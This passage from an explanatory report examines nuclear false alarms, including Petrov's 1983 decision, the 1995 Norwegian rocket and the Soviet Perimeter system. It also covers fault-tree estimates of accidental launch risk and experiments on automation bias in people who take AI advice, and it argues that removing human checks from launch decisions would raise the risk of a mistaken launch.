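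A programmer could have written a rule to ignore small attacks or require a sighting through the telescope. Petrov's distrust of the system would have been much harder to program, because the computer had already rated its own report as highly reliable.

Petrov's story varied over the years. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian research institute PIR Center, says he sometimes claimed that the telescope operators had helped him decide, and sometimes that he was forbidden to use their information. He also described a red button that retired Russian general Vasily Lata says never existed. The BBC article first says Petrov decided not to report the alarm to his superiors, then describes him calling headquarters to report a malfunction. These conflicts make the details uncertain, but even Podvig, who thinks people exaggerate the danger, sees no reason to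 doubt that Petrov called the alarm false.

### What would have had to happen before a launch

Popular accounts credit Petrov's judgement with preventing a nuclear war. He told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack, and that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have raised the alarm. Soviet relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the ailing Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, feared a surprise attack on Moscow.

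Podvig argues that later checks would have stopped the alarm. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) lists three command centres above Petrov's, belonging to the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, the top military command. From there, as Podvig reconstructs the procedure, a launch required four more steps:

1. The General Staff accepted the warning and called the country's political and military leaders into a conference.
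2. The leaders agreed to send a "preliminary command". Without it, Soviet missile forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
3. The General Staff waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
4. The leaders gave the launch order, or decided not to.

Soviet planners chose in the late 1960s to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. They had no radars near the United States to give them more time, and they believed that American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most of theirs. According to one Soviet document, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 American targets.

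Lata goes further than Podvig and says that the satellites were still on trial and played no part in launch decisions. This claim is hard to reconcile with the satellites' formal acceptance into service in December 1982 and with the automatic warning that went up the chain of command.

Earlier Soviet alarms support Podvig's view. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran a training program on the live computer to show a visiting Communist Party official how it worked. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody had started the launch procedure.

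In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it, although standing procedure required them to follow it. Computers programmed to follow the procedure would have put all the centres on alert.

Podvig argues persuasively that a different report from Petrov would not have led directly to war. But his evidence concerns procedures, mostly as described by people who served in the system, and nobody can know how frightened leaders would have used them. He accepts that Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, and that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* raises a harder case, in which the reflections looked like hundreds of launches and Petrov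 would have lost his main reason for doubt.

The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so sunlight that dazzled one satellite would miss the other.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola Peninsula. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from the site. Forden writes that it looked to the radar crew like a Trident missile fired from an American submarine to blind Russia's radars by exploding high in the atmosphere. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, similarly suggests that Russia took a single rocket so seriously because it feared an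 electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that a high-altitude nuclear explosion produces and that can disable electronics.

Norway had announced the launch in advance and told ships which areas to avoid. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators, and perhaps not the warning command centre either. The radar worked correctly, but its crew lacked information that no sensor could have supplied. An automatic system would have lacked it too unless somebody had entered the notice. Norway later changed its procedure for announcing launches.

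The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects the president with military commanders and lets them send the preliminary command. Forden accepts Yeltsin's statement and writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called the episode the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age.

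Forden also thinks the briefcase must have shown Yeltsin that no massive attack was coming, because Russian satellites were still monitoring the American missile fields around the clock. This would have been only partly reassuring, since the satellites covered bases on land and the radars would have had to detect any further missiles from submarines.

Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase that day. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officers showed Yeltsin how it worked the day after the launch. The first Russian news report wrongly stated that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had none in the region, and the agency withdrew the report about an hour later. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to look vigilant. Even if he told the truth about using the briefcase, no account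 suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command. Pry's claim therefore looks greatly overstated, though the alarm seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow.

The table shows what three simple launch rules would have done in these two alarms and two earlier ones. In March 1979, a Soviet computer that was using the path of an American missile for calibration treated it as a real attack.

| Alarm | Fires on one type of sensor | Fires on two types of sensor | Fires only after nuclear explosions |
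|---|---|---|---|
| Training program, January 1978 | Yes | No | No |
| Calibration data, March 1979 | Yes, if one missile is enough | No | No |
| Sunlight on clouds, September 1983 | Yes, if five missiles are enough | No | No |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Yes, if one missile is enough | No | No |

Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating gives the best protection against false alarms, and Podvig considers the Soviet decision not to launch on warning alone perhaps the most important safeguard. But the first explosions might kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation, so the Soviet military built Perimeter.

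### How Perimeter works

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, is a backup system for ordering a nuclear launch after an attack has killed the leadership or cut it off. Bruce Blair based an early public description on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which a rocket flew across the Soviet Union and transmitted a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The missile launched 40 minutes after the rocket.

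Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, adds the recollections of Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who had worked on Perimeter. Together the two accounts describe this sequence:

1. During a crisis, the General Staff switches Perimeter on and sends it part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shaking, radiation and changes in air pressure.
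3. If they detect explosions, Perimeter checks its links to the General Staff. If the links still work and no further signs of attack follow for a time, it stands down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew acts, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, which fire without any action by their local crews.

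Perimeter is semi-automatic because machines detect the explosions and transmit the orders, but a crew acts between those two steps. Accounts differ on how much choice the crew has. Blair wrote that the crew only carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and described the rest as totally automated. Podvig considers Perimeter essentially a communications system and says someone would still have to assess the situation before ordering a launch. He concedes that no outsider knows how much freedom the crew would have.

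The best evidence that the Soviet Union had not fully automated retaliation is a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006) quotes his complaint that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Perimeter had already passed its test by then, so he must have meant a different system, which the leadership had evidently not adopted. Belyakov's paper cannot show what Russia built later.

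Perimeter's crew might have time to think, but they would have little information that the machine lacks. The telephone would not work, and they would rely almost entirely on the same sensors that had triggered the system. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### The case for and against automatic retaliation

Perimeter's defenders argue that it makes nuclear war by mistake less likely. A leader who receives a warning and expects to die within minutes may feel forced to launch at once. If retaliation will happen even if the leader dies, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is real. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Soviet weapons designer, told Thompson that Perimeter's purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, including hotheads who might want to fire too soon.

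The rule given at the start for weighing evidence supports this argument. A miss here means holding fire during a real attack. If Perimeter cuts the harm from a miss to a tenth, launching on a warning should require evidence ten times as strong.

Perimeter gives leaders a reason to wait before launching only if they trust it and their aim is retaliation. A leader who hopes to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles before they take off gains nothing by waiting. Perimeter also adds a risk of accidental launch. Blair thought the probability was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when the General Staff might switch the system on. The conditions for a launch are also less independent than they look, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or by terrorists, could both set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff.

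The main argument against fully automatic retaliation is that it removes the last person who could refuse for a good reason. Once an attack has happened, the threat of retaliation has already failed to prevent it, and killing millions of people in the other country would not bring back the dead. Leaders might also decide that an explosion was an accident. Podvig reports, from an interview with the former Soviet official Gennady Khromov, that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion. Perimeter's crew could still refuse to fire, but they would have no way to find out whether they had a good reason to refuse.

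Supporters of automation reply that an enemy might risk an attack if it expects survivors to refuse to retaliate, so a machine that retaliates automatically is a better deterrent. Researchers have since tested part of this claim in survey experiments. The machine can deter only an enemy that knows about it, and Belyakov's paper proposed telling the adversary when the system was switched on. The Soviet Union instead kept Perimeter secret, partly because it feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. While secret, Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter other countries.

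The argument about restraint is persuasive, but it supports a reliable backup for launch orders, not removing the crew. An attacker already has to reckon with submarines that would survive and officers who are trained to fire and probably would. Replacing those officers with a machine that is certain to launch would add little deterrence, and it would remove the last chance, however small, of stopping a mistake.

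### Present status and an American equivalent

Russian officers have said several times that Perimeter still exists. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it worked and had been improved, but worried that an American first strike might leave few missiles for it to launch. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the system, also known as the Dead Hand, in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he was moving two submarines. All three Russians had an interest in making retaliation look certain, and their statements do not establish whether a crew still makes the final decision.

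Russia may also have become more willing to fire before any explosion. Since 2020, its published doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and a 2024 revision added mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that these conditions are partly meant to leave opponents uncertain, since the old reasons for waiting still apply.

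If Russia did launch on warning, the state of its warning satellites would matter a great deal. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project reported in March 2025 that Russia seemed to have only three working ones. In December 2025, it said this part of the warning system was "not in good shape". According to Shipler (2022), Podvig thinks the newer satellites can probably look straight down at the Earth, but he and Theodore Postol, who also helped reconstruct the 1983 alarm, disagree about how good they are. With too few satellites, officers would often have to judge a radar warning without a second type of sensor.

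The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders mainly by delegating authority to people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions. These conditions are much like Perimeter's, but a senior officer would have judged whether they were met. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but retired them in 1991.

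In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand". They wrote that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, decide and send an order. They suggested an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. They repeated the call in 2024.

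Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, rejected the idea within weeks. He said he strongly supported the military use of AI, except in nuclear command and control. Another reason to doubt the idea is that American submarines could still retaliate hours or days after an attack. Lowther and McGiffin have a stronger point about command, because submarines are of little use if everyone who can order them to fire is dead. But delegating authority to more people or building more robust communications would address that problem without giving the decision to a machine.

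Their proposal also differs from Perimeter in its timing. Perimeter waits until nuclear weapons have exploded and contact with the leadership has been lost, so no known false alarm could have satisfied its conditions. A system built to respond faster than a president would probably have to act on warning data, before anything had exploded. It would then be vulnerable to the same kinds of error as the Soviet computer that reported five missiles in 1983.

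## Estimating the risk of nuclear launch on a false alarm

A system that launches on warning data will start a war by mistake if a false alarm meets its launch conditions and nobody stops it. No country has launched on a false alarm, so researchers cannot measure the rate directly. They estimate it by combining the recorded number of alarms with assumptions about how people would respond.

### How often an alarm would be real

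Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an alarm is worth. If the warning system detects every real attack, the rule becomes a simple count:

probability that an alarm is real = *a* ÷ (*a* + *f*),

where *a* is the expected number of real attacks a year and *f* is the number of false alarms a year.

American officers held 147 conferences on possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, or 98 a year. If the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000 each year, a thousand years would bring, on average, one real alarm and 98,000 false ones. Only four of the 147 alarms led to a second-level meeting, called a threat assessment conference. That is a rate of 2.7 a year, so about 1 in 2,700 alarms at that level would be real.

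| Assumed chance of a real attack | Conferences on possible threats that would be real | Threat assessment conferences that would be real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 270 |
| 1 in 10 during a 30-day crisis | 1 in 82 | About 1 in 3 |

Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, but in every row except the crisis one, someone who knew only that a threat assessment conference had begun should have been almost certain that the alarm was false. Even in the crisis row, which assumes that false alarms still occur at the peacetime rate, a machine that launched at every conference would be wrong about two times in three.

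However, a sensible launch rule would require much more than a conference. The 18 months were also unusually bad. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, reports that NORAD held six threat assessment conferences in the seven years from 1977 to 1983. At that rate, and with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year, about 1 in 860 conferences would be about a real attack. Lower-level conferences on possible threats rose from 43 to 255 a year over the same period. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and revised criteria for calling a conference, so the number of lower-level conferences is a poor measure of danger.

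### Whether people can resolve an alarm in time

Most false alarms are harmless because somebody explains them within minutes. A false alarm is dangerous when it remains unexplained for longer than the time available to decide whether to launch.

Marsh calculated how long the president would have to decide in a land-based or submarine missile attack. In her model, satellites detect a land-based missile within the first two minutes of its 30-minute flight, computers take half a minute to evaluate the signal, and radar confirms it three to seven minutes later. After the conferences, and allowing three minutes to carry out a launch order, the president has 17.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide. A submarine's missile may arrive in 12 minutes, which leaves the president 2.5 minutes if radar confirms it quickly and none if it doesn't. Marsh thought six minutes was a more realistic time for carrying out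 the order, which would leave the president no time to decide how to respond to a submarine attack.

Marsh then compared two policies. Under launch on warning, a president can fire on a report from one type of sensor. She counted about one serious false alarm a year, so a president who always fired would start a war after about a year. Launch under attack requires both satellites and radar to report an attack, so two unrelated false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes to cause a mistaken launch. With one false alarm a year, the chance that another begins within 27 minutes is 27 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.00005. Marsh concluded that the average wait for such a coincidence would be at least 19,467 years.

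Marsh's figure holds only if the false alarms are unrelated. If one in a thousand had a cause that affected both types of sensor, the average wait for an accident would drop to about 950 years. Her data may include such a cause, since the test scenario of November 1979 reportedly simulated both types. Marsh was right that requiring two sensors helps a great deal, but her calculation cannot show that the average wait would be tens of thousands of years.

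In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated a much higher risk. They believed that both superpowers would feel forced to launch on warning during a serious crisis, because waiting for a second sensor would leave almost no time to respond. They estimated that under this policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

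The reasoning treats the time needed to explain an alarm as random. If the average is *y* minutes and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the share of alarms still unexplained at the deadline is

e^(−*w* ÷ *y*).

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) later adopted this formula and drew on Wallace and colleagues for its inputs. Its central value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. With the paper's most likely decision times under launch on warning, the formula gives the following results.

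| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide | Alarms still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, towards the United States | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Land-based missile, towards Russia | 16 | 1% |
| Submarine missile, towards the United States | 3.25 | 40% |
| Submarine missile, towards Russia | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

At the average American rate of false alarms from 1977 to 1983, a 30-day crisis would have about 12. The chance that at least one would remain unresolved past the deadline is under 4 per cent if they all look like land-based missiles approaching the United States, and 99 per cent if they all look like submarine missiles. The estimate that this would happen in one crisis in two therefore depends heavily on what kind of attack the false alarms resemble.

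Marsh had criticised an earlier study by Crissey and Sennott for assuming that leaders would retaliate automatically if an alarm lasted too long. She thought it ignored the officers who evaluate each warning. Wallace replied, in an interview published as *Untrustworthy PALS* (Banner, 1986), that with only a minute to decide, "a human being performs no better than a computer". Both points have some merit. People clearly did better than the computers in the American false alarms, but they usually had several minutes and a second source of data. Marsh's objection does not apply to a fully automated system, because retaliation would be automatic.

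### A fault tree for accidental war

Barrett and colleagues built the most complete public model of launch on a false alarm. It is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a disaster back to the events that could combine to cause it. Where several things must all happen, the model multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of several events would be enough, it adds their rates. For a calm period, the main branch is

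mistaken launches a year = serious false alarms a year × chance that an alarm reaches the leaders × chance that the leaders launch.

In the model, alarms arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). If the expected number of launches is *x* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*). If *x* is 0.02, that chance is about 2 per cent in one year and 18 per cent in ten.

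The crisis branch has the same form, but more alarms can enter it. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries normally require two types of sensor to agree but accept one in a crisis, so an ordinary alarm that nobody explains before the deadline can become serious. They put the chance of a crisis between 0 and 6 per cent a year, with 2 per cent the most likely value because the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the only one in 50 years. They assume a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. Together, these figures give an average of only about 14 hours of crisis a year.

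The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. This adds little to the estimated risk, since ordinary false alarms reach leaders more than ten times as often.

Few of these quantities are known, so Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from the ranges. They ran it under two assumptions about calm periods.

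| Could leaders launch by mistake in a calm period? | Mean annual probability | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| No, only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of runs combined several pessimistic values. The top of the first interval is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom, so the estimates reflect how little is known about the risk as much as the risk itself.

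Some comparisons within the model are more useful than the totals. Crises take up less than 0.2 per cent of the time but account for about half of the mean risk in the first row, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. More time to decide would also reduce the risk greatly. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. In the version where only crises are dangerous, it would fall by nine-tenths.

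### Taking people out of the model

Removing the leaders' choice means changing one term, the chance that they launch once an alarm has reached them. Barrett and colleagues estimate it by starting from the assumption that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and then updating on the record. After *n* false alarms without a launch, the average estimate is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

The estimate for calm periods is based on one such alarm, caused by the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and has an average of 1/3. The estimate for crises is based on no such alarms and has an average of 1/2.

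A machine that always launched at this point would raise both values to 1. The expected rate of mistaken launches would triple in calm periods and double in crises. Calm periods and crises each contribute about 1 percentage point to the mean annual risk of 2 per cent, so the risk would rise to about 5 per cent, with 3 points from calm periods and 2 from crises.

The increase in risk from removing the president looks modest only because officers have already filtered out most of the alarms by deciding which ones deserve the leaders' attention. The same formula can estimate the chance that an alarm gets past these officers. Suppose one country had one serious false alarm a year over the 37 years the model covers, from 1975 to 2012, and officers stopped all of them. The average chance that the next one reaches the leaders is then 1 in 39.

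| Steps the machine takes over | Expected mistaken launches a year, in calm periods | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1/39 × 1/3 = 0.009 | 117 years |
| The leaders' decision | 1 × 1/39 = 0.026 | 39 years |
| The officers' decision as well | 1 | 1 year |

On these figures, the officers reduce the risk 39-fold and the leaders threefold. A government that left the launch decision to the president but let a computer decide which alarms to pass on would give up the more effective check. The president would receive a serious false alarm every year and, with a one-in-three chance of launching each time, would start a war after about three years on average.

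In a crisis, a system that automated both steps would launch on every alarm still unexplained at the deadline. Wallace and colleagues estimated that this would happen in about half of all lengthy crises. If the chance of a crisis averages 2.7 per cent a year, as in the fault tree, crises alone would produce a mistaken launch in about 1.3 per cent of years.

The bottom row of the table describes a machine that fires on anything that would have made officers call a threat assessment conference. Barrett and colleagues say these conferences were called when two types of sensor agreed, but at least three of the four in 1979 and 1980 began without such agreement. A machine that read the sensors directly and fired only when two types agreed would have rejected those three alarms, and perhaps the fourth.

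A machine that wrongly treated one serious alarm in four as real would still start a war every four years on average. To match the people in the top row, it could make that mistake in no more than one alarm in 117. Four alarms, or even the six in Marsh's table, are too few to establish whether any rule would achieve that.

### Weak points in the estimates

The estimate that replacing the leaders would triple the risk depends on the Norwegian rocket alone. If Podvig is right to doubt that Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase that day, no leader is known to have faced a launch decision because of a false alarm, and the formula gives a 1/2 chance that leaders would launch instead of 1/3. The mean risk in calm periods would then be 50% higher, and automation would double it instead of tripling it. Barrett and colleagues also treat the rocket inconsistently. They count it when estimating how leaders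 respond, but use a formula for zero occurrences when estimating how often alarms reach leaders. Counting it there too would roughly double that estimate.

If leaders would launch on a false alarm with probability *q*, replacing them with a machine that always launches multiplies the risk by 1 ÷ *q*. Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, thought *q* would be high in a crisis. According to Blair (2014), he said a president would need far more will to withhold an attack than to authorise one. If *q* were 0.9, replacing the president would raise the risk by only about 11 per cent, though the risk would already be alarming. If presidents would launch on only one false alarm in a hundred, replacing them would multiply the risk by a hundred. The case for keeping the launch decision with leaders is therefore strongest for people who trust them not to launch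 on a false alarm.

The alarm rates are also old. Barrett and colleagues used American figures for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that they still applied and that Russia's were similar. They tested lower rates and found that the risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms. The simplified table shows why. With one serious alarm every two years instead of every year, officers would have stopped about 18 alarms instead of 37, so their estimated reliability would be lower, and the average wait for an alarm to reach the leaders would rise only from 39 years to 41. The calm-period estimate therefore does little more than restate that no alarm was promoted in 37 years, and it contains almost no information about how good the sensors were.

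The model may not apply to Russia. If Russian leaders would wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as Podvig believes the Soviet plan required, a Russian false alarm would not cause a launch. Russia receives half of the alarms in the model and has less time to resolve them, so excluding Russian launches would remove at least half of the estimated risk from ordinary false alarms in a crisis.

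Other errors make the estimates too low. The model treats false alarms as independent, but all six in Marsh's table came in three consecutive years, and several stemmed from the same new computer system. Independence would be even less plausible in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to danger, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so a radar failure, which would normally reduce the number of warnings, could add one.

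The fault tree accounts for part of this by requiring evidence from only one type of sensor during a crisis. It does not account for the possibility that one side's precautions set off the other side's alarms, or that a crisis makes false alarms more frequent as well as more convincing. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they may have left out many ways for the system to fail, and recommend paying more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values.

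### Estimates that do not count alarms

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020), an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the annual probability of full-scale nuclear war from any cause by ruling out values that were obviously too high or too low. At 10 per cent a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years of nuclear deterrence. At 0.1 per cent, present policies could be expected to last about 1,000 years, which he found too optimistic. He therefore put the risk at about 1 per cent a year, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent.

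The upper limit is well founded, but the lower one is mostly intuition. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of sixty years without a nuclear war would be 55 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be 94 per cent, so the record slightly favours the lower figure. Hellman's result is close to the 0.9 per cent median from Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, but this is weak confirmation. His estimate covers every route to nuclear war, while theirs covers only mistakes about an attack, and they took their chance of a crisis from his earlier work.

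That earlier work, from 2008, covered only one path to war. Hellman compared the resulting risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent a year, which implies an annual risk of about 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. He became much more worried after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compared the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the new risk to playing once a year during the war. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1 to 17 per cent.

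Hellman's best argument for a higher figure, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, is that near misses provide information that a count of wars leaves out. His example is Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000 and so appeared perfectly safe, even though its tyres had failed far more often than those of other airliners and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who studied these partial failures could have recognised the danger.

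It is harder to estimate how likely a nuclear near miss was to escalate. Hellman suggests a 25 per cent chance that a Soviet submarine would have fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that by other accounts the submarine was never close to firing. They collected 60 incidents and described 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, but declined to calculate a probability because it would have required too much guesswork. Two of them had worked on the 2013 fault tree, so their caution is a good reason not to treat its 2 per cent estimate as a measurement.

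James Scouras, of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, considers projections of such figures over a decade or more suspect because the world changes too quickly. A constant risk of 2 per cent a year would make a mistaken launch more likely than not within 35 years, but the risk may not stay constant that long.

### How much better the sensors would have to be

A moderately better sensor, or an AI classifier that interprets its signals more accurately, could eliminate most false alarms without missing more attacks. In the bell-curve example at the start, both errors were about 2 per cent when real hazards scored 4 on average and the threshold was 2. If a better classifier raised that average to 5, the threshold could rise to 3. Misses would stay at 2 per cent, but false alarms would fall to 0.13 per cent, about a seventeenth of the earlier rate.

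If leaders no longer made the decision, false alarms would have to fall by two-thirds in calm periods and by half in crises to keep the risk the same. That seems achievable, at least compared with the systems of 1980. If the officers were replaced as well, false alarms would have to fall 117-fold, or by more than 99 per cent, based on the figures in the table. In the bell-curve example, raising the average score for real hazards from 4 to about 5.6 would be enough.

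But the bell curves describe only errors in reading signals. Test data and a faulty circuit caused two of the four serious alarms in 1979 and 1980, and a perfect classifier attached to the satellites and radars would not have stopped either. To prevent them, engineers would have had to protect the whole path from the sensor to the launch order, including the classifier's own software.

Any improvement would be almost impossible to prove. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms happen less than once in 117 years would take about 350 years without one. Running extra copies of the classifier would not shorten the wait, because they would all process the same events. Engineers could test the classifier on decades of recorded data, but this would cover only causes of error that had already occurred. New equipment may also be worse at first. The Union of Concerned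 Scientists (2016), which argued against China building a warning system and putting its weapons on alert, warned that false alarms have been more common in the early years of such systems.

Commanders might also use a better classifier to get earlier warnings instead of fewer false ones. According to the Nautilus Institute's (2026) summary of a US Strategic Command instruction, the doctrine for warning of regional attacks accepts possible false warnings in return for more time to alert people. This is reasonable when the response is to take shelter, but it would be dangerous if the same alarm could launch a missile.

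Better sensors would help a system with a human check as much as a fully automated one. If a classifier cut false alarms by nine-tenths, the risk would fall by nine-tenths in both, and the system with the human check would still be safer. Better accuracy can make automation less dangerous, but the reason to automate has to be the time it saves. That time is most valuable against submarine missiles, when leaders may have three minutes or less to decide. Warnings of these attacks are also the most likely to remain unexplained at the deadline, so a machine that saved time by acting sooner would be acting on the warnings people had the least chance to check.

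## Experiments on human supervisors and AI decision-makers

Estimates of nuclear risk depend heavily on how people respond to a machine's warning, but very few people have had to judge a serious one. Experimenters can give hundreds of volunteers the same false warning and count how many accept it. They can also have an AI model make the decisions in a simulated crisis and repeat it thousands of times. These counts are firmer evidence than the guesses in a fault tree, although participants don't believe that a wrong answer will kill anyone.

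### People who supervise machines

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. Students with the aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, although this went against their training and the gauges were always right.

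The same group then tried several remedies. Two-person crews made both kinds of mistake as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced wrong actions but not missed events. Holding students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced errors.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at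 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. These figures measure willingness to defer to the AI, which was only sometimes a mistake because much of the advice was correct.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Those trials include many in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, civilians followed it about 18 per cent of the time and cadets about 8 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

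Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. Timing and participation could also have contributed, since the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean widespread distrust of algorithms. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which participants had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change.

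Both experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. In a control room the alarm usually comes first, so real supervisors may defer more often. Real aids are also right far more often than the ones in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a concern for driverless cars and air defences, where the computer is usually right. Missile warning is different, because NORAD's officers dealt with many possible threats and none was an attack. They would have learned to doubt the machine, so they might have been more likely to dismiss a real attack than to believe a false alarm.

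Professional training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its answers. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on half of the cases. That group scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for doctors who received error-free advice. The doctors could have consulted other sources, but they had no patient in front of them.

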